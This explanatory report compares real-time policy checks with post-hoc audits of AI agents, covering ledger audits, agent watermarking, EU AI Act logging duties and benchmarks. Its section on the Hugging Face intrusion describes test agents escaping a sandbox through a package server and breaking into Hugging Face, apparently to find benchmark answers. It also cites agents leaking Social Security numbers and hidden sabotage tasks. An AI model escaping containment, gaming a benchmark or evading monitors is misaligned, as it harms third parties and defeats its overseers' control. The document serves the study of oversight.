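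Wang and colleagues report that workflows that passed verification performed 11.94% better on average than those that failed, across five models, on 50 difficult software problems and 100 questions about research papers. This suggests that the formal check finds real defects in workflows. The comparison doesn't measure compliance with any policy, or how often the model acting as judge was right.

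### Harm spread over compliant steps

Suppose a firm requires a director to approve any transfer above 10,000. Its payment agent sends three transfers of 4,000 to the same supplier in one afternoon, and all three pass. If the firm meant to limit only single payments, nothing has gone wrong. If it meant that no supplier should receive more than 10,000 a day without a director's approval, it needs a different check:

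paid(p, d) + amount ≤ 10,000

Here paid(p, d) is the total that payee p has already received on day d. The first two transfers bring the total to 8,000. The third would bring it to 12,000, so the checker holds it for the director. A more accurate check of each transfer by itself would have made no difference, because none exceeded the limit.

The new rule exposes questions that were easy to miss in the old one. A supplier with two bank accounts could receive 20,000 if the checker treats each account as a separate payee. The same could happen if two agents keep separate totals. The firm also has to decide whether a "day" ends at midnight or means any 24-hour period.

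*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes this and three related patterns, using invented examples, mostly from insurance. In one, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. A check finds losses of $210,000 and lets the account through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check never runs again. The fix is to apply the rule again just before the insurer commits itself.

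In a harder case, an insurer escalates any account with at least three material exceptions, and an agent finds four. Later steps resolve one as an address error, remove another as a duplicate and classify a third as immaterial, which leaves one. Each decision is defensible, but together they prevent the account from being escalated, which none of those steps had the authority to decide. The checker has to recount from the original evidence, and then someone must judge again which exceptions are material. If the checker and the agent use similar language models, they may well make the same mistake.

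Summaries can also undermine human approval. In another of the group's examples, a submission contains five facts that matter to an underwriter. It is summarized three times, and each summary stays close to the text before it, but only one of the facts reaches the underwriter. She approves an account that she would have referred if she had seen the full file. Comparing the decision with the original file would fix this, but it would take almost as much work as making the decision without automation, and it is impossible if the software has deleted the original.

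Kurady and colleagues report no measurements, so their examples show that such violations are possible but not how common they are. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that many checkers act only when an agent is about to change something. If a policy requires the agent to identify a customer before discussing an account, the violation happens in the conversation, so a check on a later account change comes too late. The paper proves that even an ideal checker can keep an agent following a required procedure only if it acts at every point where the agent could first depart from that procedure.

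For *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) wrote four policies that require combining facts from different parts of a run, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Language models then read 300 complete runs and rated how suspicious each was. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.706 and one with 31 billion scored 0.713. The larger model scored 0.986 at spotting payments that added up to more than $100, but only 0.630 at spotting unmentioned recipients.

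Scripts that compared addresses and added up amounts supplied the correct answers. For these policies, a short program could therefore correctly decide cases that the models often got wrong after reading the whole run. A formal rule helps here because it combines facts reliably, as long as someone has specified which facts to combine.

### Harm that no rule names

P-7 covers only emails with attachments. If the agent pastes the text of a contract into the body of an email to press@example.net, it complies with P-7 as written, and a perfect translation of the rule would also allow this. The firm can extend the rule to all external emails, but the agent might then put the text in a calendar invitation.

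Zheng and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real privacy policies. They tested agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, whose policies did not explicitly protect US Social Security numbers. All four agents refused to enter such a number into a web search. When the group disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents entered the number, DeepSeek's asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. AudAgent could block the action after the group added a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers. An auditor using the original policies would have had no specific rule to apply.

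A firm can reduce its exposure by forbidding everything that it hasn't expressly allowed. The calendar invitation would then fail because no rule permits it. This limits which kinds of action an agent can take, but not the content of the permitted ones. An agent with a valid grant can still email the right contract to the right lawyer and add a sentence that concedes the client's case.

### How much formal rules can cover

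The case for formal rules is stronger than these examples may suggest. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that conventional software could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with defined jobs, including customer service and medical work. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the prompt.

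When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations on one benchmark from 52% to 20%, but an operator that can't tolerate a single wrong cancellation still needs the check. The checks left task completion unchanged or improved it, perhaps because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries something else.

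Writing a formal rule is useful even before anyone enforces it, because the writer has to decide what the policy means. For the transfer limit, that meant choosing whether to cap single payments or daily totals. Nagarajan and colleagues dropped two other policies from their benchmark because the wording was ambiguous. An operator that finds such an ambiguity while drafting can ask the policy's owner to resolve it before it leads to a loss.

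Critics can reply that the rules that matter most are semantic, such as whether a bank's advice suited the customer or whether a law firm's email betrayed a confidence. Checks on amounts and recipients may cover most of the rules but address little of the harm. The 74% figure doesn't show otherwise, because it counts every requirement equally. It also comes from benchmarks that state verifiable requirements, and most benchmarks don't. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% state no requirements at all, while another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They consider this a failure to specify what safety means, though it may also reflect how hard safety is to specify for an agent with an open-ended job.

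How much structural rules can cover depends on the agent's job. An agent that issues refunds can do most of its damage through actions that a structural rule describes well. For an agent that gives advice, much of the risk is in the text, where structural rules have little to check. Many practical policies combine structural rules with human judgement by requiring a record of that judgement. Under P-7, for example, a program checks the approval, but the approver has to judge whether the recipient ought to have the file.

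## Auditing after the fact

A check that runs before an action can use only the rules a firm has already written and the facts available at that moment. When the document agent tries to email a contract to press@example.net, the checker can look for a grant. If a newspaper quotes the contract three weeks later and the client complains, only a post-hoc audit can take those events into account, though by then the contract is public.

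### The stages of an audit

Suppose nothing blocked the email to press@example.net on 6 March, and on 27 March the client complains that a newspaper has quoted her contract. The firm asks an auditor to find out whether its agent was responsible. The work has six stages:

1. Secure the records. The auditor copies the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway, hashes the copies and asks the firm to suspend automatic deletion.
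2. Reconstruct events. The auditor puts the entries in order, allowing for clocks that disagree, and finds the run in which the agent read the contract.
3. Reconcile the sources. The auditor matches each delivery at the gateway to an entry in the agent's log and to a grant, then investigates whatever is left over.
4. Apply the policy. The auditor uses the version of P-7 that was in force on 6 March. No grant covers the email, so it broke the rule.
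5. Assign responsibility. A user may have asked for the email, or a hidden instruction in a case paper may have prompted it. Either way, the mail gateway delivered it without checking for a grant.
6. Report. The auditor states the findings, the questions that remain undecidable and the records that would have settled them.

Mistakes in the first stage are the hardest to correct. Nian and colleagues point out that an audit can use only the records that survive. It can't add fields that nobody captured or strengthen a log's protection retroactively. For example, a signature that the auditor adds on 28 March can't reveal changes made in the three weeks before.

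The stages don't always run in this order. Reconciliation may turn up a delivery that is missing from the agent's log, and the auditor then has to go back and secure another system's records before they expire.

Nian and colleagues call the time from a violation to the auditor's finding the audit detection latency. Here it is at least three weeks.

### Evidence that arrives later

The auditor can use the client's complaint to find one email among thousands. The complaint isn't proof, since someone at the client's own company might have leaked the contract, but the auditor can ask other parties for their records, which a live check can't wait for. If the newspaper agreed to help, for example, its mail server logs could confirm that the email arrived.

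Outcomes are especially useful for checking semantic rules, such as a rule against identifying a client. Before an email goes out, it may be hard to tell whether "the dentist in Leeds who sued her landlord last spring" identifies the client. If the recipient replies and names her, the auditor knows that the description identified her.

An auditor can also apply rules that didn't exist when the agent acted. After the complaint, the firm might forbid the agent to email any address that the user hasn't mentioned. Applying this rule to last year's runs would show how many other emails went to such addresses, though not that the agent broke the policy in force at the time. The firm may need to warn the clients concerned. The obvious way to check is to reread every stored run for each new rule.

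### Write once, check many

Nagarajan and colleagues tested a method that uses less compute. A language model, the writer, reads each run once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The writer never sees a policy and is instructed to leave out judgements. When a new rule arrives, another model call, the reader, gets the rule and the ledger but not the run. It returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. This ledger summarises an existing record, so unlike the ledger that a second writer keeps, it adds no independent evidence.

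The group compared two ledger formats. A structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions and the user's constraints. A narrative ledger describes every action in order, with its recipients, amounts and results, in about 1,100 tokens. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 wrote and read the ledgers. For comparison, it also reread the full runs.

The main tests used 900 stored runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. In half of the SHADE-Arena runs, the agent completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The other two benchmarks, τ-bench and τ²-bench, cover customer service. Some policies forbade a single action, some expressed the same ban without naming the tool, and others required the reader to combine facts.

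The group measured accuracy as the chance that a violating run got a higher suspicion score than a compliant one. Reading narrative ledgers was significantly more accurate than rereading on four of the eight sets of policies, with no significant difference on the other four. The scores below come from a repeat of the experiment, which gave nearly the same results. The last row comes from a separate test on 159 runs in which agents operated a computer.

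| Runs and policies | Rereading the run | Reading the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, one forbidden action | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts combined | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| τ-bench, one forbidden action | 0.830 | 0.938 |
| τ-bench, same bans reworded | 0.769 | 0.920 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.896 | 0.770 |

The group's other results suggest that a summary can beat the original partly because it is shorter. A SHADE-Arena run typically has about 28,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one rule. When the group gave the reader the full action log as well as the ledger, the reader's score on the combined policies fell from 0.777 to 0.691.

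The ledger also has to keep each action and its details together. The narrative ledger recorded an action's recipient, amount or file in the same entry as the action in 71% of cases, compared with only 30% for the structured ledger. One structured ledger combined ten purchases into a single line and omitted an amount that a spending rule depended on.

The ledger's advantage over rereading shrank with a larger model. With 31 billion parameters, rereading was still worse than the ledger on SHADE-Arena's combined policies, but it was better at spotting single forbidden actions in that benchmark. It was also better on the τ-bench policies that required counting orders and adding up totals.

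These scores don't measure how many violations an operator would catch, so the group set thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of compliant runs. The ledger reader caught 60% of violations of SHADE-Arena's combined policies, compared with 45% for the larger model and 6% for the same model rereading. The ledger reader can help choose which runs a person should examine, but it missed 40% of violations, so its results can't support a claim that every run complied.

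### What a ledger costs and what it leaves out

Writing a ledger for a SHADE-Arena run and checking one policy takes about 34,000 tokens, while rereading the run takes 30,100. Each further check takes 2,100 tokens with the ledger and another 30,100 without it. If W is the cost of writing the ledger, L the cost of checking it and R the cost of rereading, the ledger is cheaper for k policies when

k > W / (R − L)

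Here that is 31,900 / 28,000, or about 1.1, so the ledger saves tokens from the second policy onward. Eight policies take 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without. The saving is about half on τ-bench, where runs are shorter. It can disappear if the firm knows all its policies in advance, because one call can check them together. When the group put ten policies into a single call, rereading was about as accurate as using ledgers and used about as many tokens.

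The ledger did badly when the evidence was in long files and command outputs, as in the computer-use test. It also did worse than rereading on two policies about what a message said, one of which forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else. That rule resembles "disclose nothing that identifies a client", so ledgers seem weakest on semantic rules, where later evidence is most useful. In τ²-bench, where customers can also use tools, ledgers often failed to record who had acted, and the reader blamed the agent for what the customer did.

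A simple script can sometimes replace the writer. On τ-bench, a script that listed tool calls and their arguments scored 0.963 on single forbidden actions, slightly above the ledger, though for half the runs it used arguments that the writer never saw. On policies that combined facts, the script scored at chance.

Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test agents that try to make the writer omit something. Any fact the writer leaves out is missing from every later check, so they advise firms to keep the original runs and have a person review them before any serious decision.

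### Finding the author when the logs are gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text, for example when several agents contributed to a report that someone then pasted into an email without the logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides each agent's identity in its choice of words.

Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. An auditor who holds all the keys can compute a score xⱼ(a) for how well token j fits the pattern of agent a. One token reveals little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

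f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

If the averages for one passage are 0.21 for agent A, 0.02 for B and −0.01 for C, A probably wrote it. The auditor marks a boundary between authors wherever a different agent begins to have the highest average.

In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text got at most 32% right. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so most of the benefit comes from having any hidden signal. The signal caused no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

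Identifying which agent caused a failure is harder. The group tried three ways for a model to do this from a transcript, with and without the agents' names. The table shows how often each was right.

| Method | Names present, no tracing | Names present, tracing | Names removed, no tracing | Names removed, tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
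| Binary search | 44.1% | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

Tracing recovers about half of the accuracy lost when the names are missing. But an auditor who used this evidence to decide which agent to blame would still be wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

The method works only if every agent used it when writing, so it can't help with text from an agent that nobody had prepared. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the group didn't consider agents that suppress or forge it. A firm that rents a model may also be unable to adjust the model's word choices.

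Tool calls are also hard to watermark. *TRACE* (2026), a watermarking paper unrelated to the attestation specification of the same name, explains that most of the tokens that carry a text watermark disappear when software turns a decision into a structured call. The agent also often has only one sensible tool to choose, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. Implicit execution tracing might therefore show which agent drafted the email to the press, but it couldn't show which agent sent it or whether a grant existed.

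### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, apparently to look for the benchmark's solutions. They got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, which they had also used as a message board.

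The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
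| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that an intruder has administrator control of Artifactory, and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents |

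Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security signals. The company cut the agents off about two and a half days after they entered, but it couldn't tell whose they were. In its first disclosure, it suggested that they were running on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. They were actually running on an unreleased OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

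OpenAI took 12 days to connect the escape of 8 July to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that started OpenAI's own response came on 19 July and concerned other activity, on OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the intrusion.

Neither company had enough evidence to answer the question alone, but they answered it by comparing their records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside service.

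OpenAI had relevant evidence long before July. By its own account, responders had linked the message board to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. Better logs wouldn't have helped much if nobody understood the existing ones.

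### What the records could and couldn't settle

The most detailed surviving record of the attack on Hugging Face came from the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from a computer that the agents had used as a base, which belonged to another company's customer. It recovered about 17,600 actions dated 9 to 13 July and matched them with its own platform logs. Schneier (2026) quotes the resulting timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. If Hugging Face hadn't reached that computer in time, it would have had to rely much more on its own logs.

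OpenAI kept the storage from the Artifactory server it shut down on 5 July, along with files from the outside account. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines. Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder's foothold but can erase evidence, so an investigator needs a copy of the machine first.

Several questions remained open. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most of their encrypted commands, so 17,600 is a minimum. It inferred the agents' motive. OpenAI reports that agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own, and that it found no evidence that any other task ran the replacement. This is weak evidence that none did if OpenAI's logs would not have captured such a run.

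Attributing actions to particular agents was probably harder than necessary because, until early July, many of OpenAI's test tasks shared a single Artifactory credential. A log that identifies users by that credential can show that some agent acted, but not which one.

Even full technical attribution wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI traces most of the activity to its research model, but people chose to give the agents a shared credential and to let the June run continue. Schneier asks why US authorities aren't prosecuting the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

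### Reading thousands of actions

The campaign lasted about four and a half days. Reading its 17,600 actions at one per minute would take a person 12.2 days without sleep, or about 37 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, but reading one cluster per minute would still take 13 working days.

Hugging Face used language models instead, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial model providers blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An auditor who plans to use a hosted model should therefore test it on this kind of material before an incident.

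A fast reading can still be wrong. SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that the records were full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like attack tools. The Hearsay tests showed that language models also often fail to detect altered logs.

A firm may prefer to read a sample. Suppose three of its 10,000 runs last year contained a serious violation, and an auditor reads 300 at random. The auditor has about a 9% chance of finding any of the three. Sampling works well for estimating the rate of a frequent fault, but it will usually miss a rare one. The auditor can improve the odds by starting with runs that drew complaints or that a ledger reader flagged, but that sample won't show how common violations are overall.

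### Who carries out the audit

An outside auditor can examine only what the firm provides. Nian and colleagues cite work by Birhane and others on how auditors of AI systems can lack the access and resources they need. If the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to avoid findings that might make it lose the next contract, even if nobody asks it to change the report.

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to review the intrusion. According to Fortune (2026), their analysis runs to 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the first message board in May, the June decision to let the run continue, or the week it took OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account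 of why it missed the early signs.

The news site breached.company reports that METR and Redwood worked on site and took no payment. If so, they had no fee to lose, but OpenAI still set the scope. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was one of the outside experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so it worked for the company under investigation.

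Hugging Face's account is a better check on OpenAI's because Hugging Face was the injured party and had logs that OpenAI didn't control. It still relied on OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped, since only OpenAI held those records. When an agent emails a contract to the wrong person, the client has reason to investigate but holds none of the logs, and the recipient, who may have a copy of the email, has little reason to look into it.

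## Real-time proof and later audit compared

Suppose the firm with the document agent can afford either real-time proofs or thorough audits, but not both. To choose, it needs to know which failures each would catch. With real-time proofs, a checker in front of the mail server matches each email to a grant under P-7 and issues a signed certificate for every email it allows. With later audits, an auditor comes in April to examine the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway, and can also ask outsiders for their records.

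### A breach of a rule fixed in advance

The agent tries to email a contract to press@example.net after a user confirms the email in the chat interface. The checker finds no grant, so it refuses the email and logs the refusal. Without the checker, the email would be sent. An auditor could still find the breach in April, because the gateway would show the delivery and a complete grant log would contain no matching grant, but by then the newspaper would have had the contract for weeks. Neither approach can show what the user meant to authorise.

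Certificates can also help with emails that complied. In Zhao's example, the firm lost an hour of the grant log, so nobody could tell whether one March email had a grant. A certificate containing a copy of any signed grant, stored when the email was sent, would have settled the question.

### An email outside the recorded path

If the agent finds a mail password and emails the contract without going through the checker, the existing certificates stay valid and do not show that the email was sent.

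An auditor might find the email in the gateway's log, or learn of it when the newspaper quotes the contract. But if people share the agent's account, the auditor may not be able to show that the agent sent it. If the agent used a form on an outside website, the auditor would need the website owner's help. Nian and colleagues list a general form of this problem as unsolved, in which several parties need to reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the record.

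If no independent system recorded the email and nobody complains about it, neither approach will reveal it.

### A rule adopted after the event

In April, the firm forbids the agent to email any address that the user hasn't mentioned. The March certificates show compliance with version 3 of P-7, which has no such condition. An auditor can apply the new rule to the stored runs. A program could do the same with the certificates, but only if they contain the recipient's address and the text of the user's request. A hash of the request would not be enough, because nobody can recover the text from it.

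Both approaches fail if the new rule depends on something that nobody recorded. For example, the firm might forbid the agent from sending one user a file that it opened for another. If the logs don't show which user the agent opened each file for, no one can apply the rule to what the agent did in March.

The firm could prepare for future rules by recording more than it needs today. However, Nian and colleagues warn that comprehensive records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction and restricted access, but haven't shown that records protected this way would still suffice for an audit.

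### A disclosure that no rule forbids

Suppose a person approves sending a contract to the outside lawyer, and the agent adds a sentence about another client's divorce to the body of the email. The recipient and the attachment match what the person approved, so the email complies with P-7 and the certificate is correct. An auditor who applied P-7 would also find that the email complies.

The auditor can do more if the other client complains. They can read the email, establish who received it and recommend a new rule. They still can't report a breach of P-7. A court or professional regulator would have to decide whether the firm broke a duty of confidentiality. Without a complaint, an auditor who checks only recipients, hashes and grants would probably never read the sentence.

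### An operator that falsifies its own records

Finally, suppose the firm itself wants to hide that its agent emailed the newspaper without a grant. It controls the checker, the signing keys and all three logs, so it can create a backdated grant, issue a matching certificate and alter the logs to agree. Every signature will verify, so an auditor who sees only these records will conclude that the email complied.

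Evidence held outside the firm makes falsifying records harder under both approaches. An outsider who stored a checkpoint of the logs before the firm altered them can detect the changes. Attestation by another company's hardware can prove that the published checker ran, but not that the firm gave it a genuine grant. An auditor can question staff or ask the model provider for its copies of the agent's calls. Dai and colleagues used such copies to verify their own ledger. If the firm falsified the records from the start and no outside evidence contradicts them, neither approach can expose the falsification.

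| Case | Real-time proof | Later audit | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of P-7 | Stops the email for lack of a grant | Finds the breach weeks later, if the grant log is complete | What the user meant to authorise |
| Email outside the recorded path | Shows nothing, and existing certificates stay valid | Finds the email if another system or person has a record | An email that left no independent record and drew no complaint |
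| Rule adopted later | Shows compliance with the old rule | Applies the new rule to stored runs | Compliance that depends on a field nobody recorded |
| Disclosure that no rule forbids | Correctly shows compliance with P-7 | Establishes the facts after a complaint | A breach of P-7, since there was none |
| Operator falsifies its records | Gives valid certificates for false records, unless outside evidence conflicts | Exposes the falsification if outside evidence conflicts | Consistent falsification with no outside evidence against it |

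Timing explains why the checker does better at stopping a known kind of breach and the auditor does better with new rules and complaints. Catching the unrecorded email and the falsified logs depends more on whether someone outside the agent's or the firm's control kept a record, since a firm that checks every email in real time could still miss both.

### Inspection, enforcement and recovery

Nian and colleagues make a more general argument about timing. They divide the methods into three classes according to when they operate.

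*Detect* means inspecting code and configuration before deployment. An inspector might find that the email tool writes no structured log, or that nobody has pinned the version of a third-party skill. This reveals likely gaps in the evidence but not what the agent will do.

*Enforce* means intercepting actions during the run. Nian and colleagues argue that this is the only stage at which software can both observe a live action and create protected evidence of it. But the software can observe only the actions that pass through it, and it is usually more reliable at identifying the component that acted than the chain of delegation behind the action.

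*Recover* means reconstructing events afterwards. An auditor can combine records from several systems, but can't add a field that nobody captured.

The group concludes that, in practice, no single stage can supply everything an audit needs. Its evidence on inspection is a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. These security flaws are only indirect evidence that the projects would leave poor records. The group's evidence on enforcement comes from Aegis, and its evidence on recovery comes from implicit execution tracing.

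Members of the group developed all three tools, and the group has not yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system. It has also proposed an Auditability Card, a set of six questions about the evidence a system leaves. According to the group's sample card for Aegis, the system has no built-in recovery when logs are missing and depends on outside evidence.

The argument is convincing about what each stage can observe but is less informative about who controls the records, since a gateway counts as enforcement whether the firm or an outside company runs it.

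### What CatchBench found

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated methods find problems when given the configuration before a run, part of the run's record or the finished record. The benchmark has 1,187 configurations and 1,162 runs. Its lead author, Yue Zhao, also co-wrote *Auditable Agents* and wrote the email example, so it is not an independent check on the argument above.

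The table shows the main questions and scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for partial records are averages over the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each run.

| Record | Question | Measure | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which permissions does the task not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
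| Partial, coding tasks | Will the run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| Partial, customer service | Will the run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| Finished, coding tasks | Did the run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| Finished, customer service | Did the run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
| Finished, known failures | Which step caused the failure? | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.452 |

The configuration score can't be compared with the others because the question, data and measure all differ. Even the 0.850 figure is less reliable than it looks, since it comes from one training run of a method whose results vary widely between runs.

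In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues applied the same methods to progressively longer parts of the same runs, so that only the amount of evidence changed. On the coding tasks, a method that used the run's length and the links between its steps scored 0.742 with the first quarter of the record and 0.804 with all of it.

The first-quarter score is misleading as evidence that a monitor can detect trouble early. Failed runs in this set tend to be shorter, and the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which a live monitor wouldn't know. A method that used only length scored 0.794 with the first quarter. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good score at 25% doesn't amount to a working alarm.

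On the customer-service tasks, no method reached the group's threshold of 0.70, even with the finished record. An auditor with a complete record may also fail to find what caused a failure. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45% of 126 failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which the group tested separately, scored 45% to 50%.

The configuration tests show that a benchmark can easily make a method look better than it is. In one of the six data sources, the tool needed for the task was always listed first. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms, without checking what any tool did.

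The group also planted faults in real runs, but a simple check could find one set of them from traces the editing left. The group therefore did not count the planted faults as evidence. Anyone who tests Zhao's audit method by planting violations, as he proposes, will have to avoid the same problem.

CatchBench supports the claim that different records can be used to answer different questions, but it doesn't test how well real-time proofs or later audits detect rule breaches. Whether an agent finishes a coding task doesn't show whether it followed the rules, since it can break a rule to finish.

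### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 is one of the four articles of the EU's AI Act that matter most for the records of high-risk systems. It requires such systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and help the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 12 prescribes no log format and doesn't mention tamper-proofing.

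Articles 19 and 26 require providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it, to keep logs for at least six months, though other laws may require them to keep logs longer. A firm that deleted its March logs after six months could not check them against a rule adopted in November.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. As Zhao points out, a log of confirmations doesn't show that they can do either. A proof that a person approved an email under P-7 doesn't show this either.

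The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the four articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and screening job applicants. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

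The document agent would probably fall outside these duties, because summarising and emailing a firm's case papers doesn't obviously match a use listed in Annex III. An agent that scored loan applications would be much more likely to fall under them.

The 2026 regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office powers to investigate after the fact. With some exceptions, the Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to retain data and appoint independent auditors. A company that gives it false or incomplete information can face a fine.

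These powers would help with an operator that falsifies its records, because investigators would not have to rely on the documents it chose to provide. But investigators can't recover a log that the operator never wrote. The Office also wouldn't supervise a firm that only deploys an agent built on another company's model; a national authority would normally do that.

None of these provisions accepts a machine-generated proof in place of an inspection or audit. They don't require regular outside audits of most Annex III systems either. Only the biometric systems in Annex III can currently need an assessment by an outside body. For most of the others, a provider could include signed events and certificates in the logs that the Act requires.

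### Unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out, but neither is finished. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had become a final draft, and Zhao's references still list it as one in September.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* is the European counterpart. It will contain requirements and guidance on logging for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave about six months before the Annex III duties begin. Zhao found it listed as "under approval" at the end of September.

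Until the standards are final, vendors can interpret Article 12 in ways that favour their products. The Help Net Security article is by the developer of Asqav, a tool that signs each agent action with a key the agent doesn't hold and chains the signatures together. He argues that any design following these principles will satisfy Article 12's aim. Like other signed logs, such a design would protect existing entries without ensuring that every action has one.

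### FINRA and Illinois

FINRA's December 2025 report covers supervision, record-keeping, and the testing and monitoring of agents. *Proof of Execution* maps its certificates to existing rules on supervision and record-keeping at US brokerage firms. For example, it presents the hash-chained event record as support for the duty to keep accurate books. Rhodes and Kang, who built the system, made this mapping themselves, so it isn't evidence that FINRA would accept a certificate. They state that their system does not replace supervision.

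Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A certificate from the audited company's own software wouldn't be independent, though an auditor could use it as evidence.

### Could proofs replace periodic audits?

The argument for replacing most periodic audits is that they are late and often incomplete. An auditor who visits once a year may read only a sample of the emails, whereas a checker examines each one before it goes out. If every email must pass through the checker, and it refuses any without a grant, a yearly search for such emails seems to repeat the checker's work.

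Rhodes and Kang come close to this view when they write that, with their system, audit "shifts from log interpretation to deterministic replay". But this describes a different way to audit, and their statement about supervision suggests that they don't expect certificates to be enough on their own. The developer of Asqav makes a narrower claim, about logging duties rather than audits.

Nian and colleagues hold that real-time methods supply better evidence for audits. They argue that blocked actions still need an explanation, allowed actions still need a record, and someone must be able to establish who overrode the checker if a person did so. They accept that blocking matters a great deal and regard enforcement as one of the main ways to make later audits possible. Zhao similarly treats signed logs as useful but insufficient.

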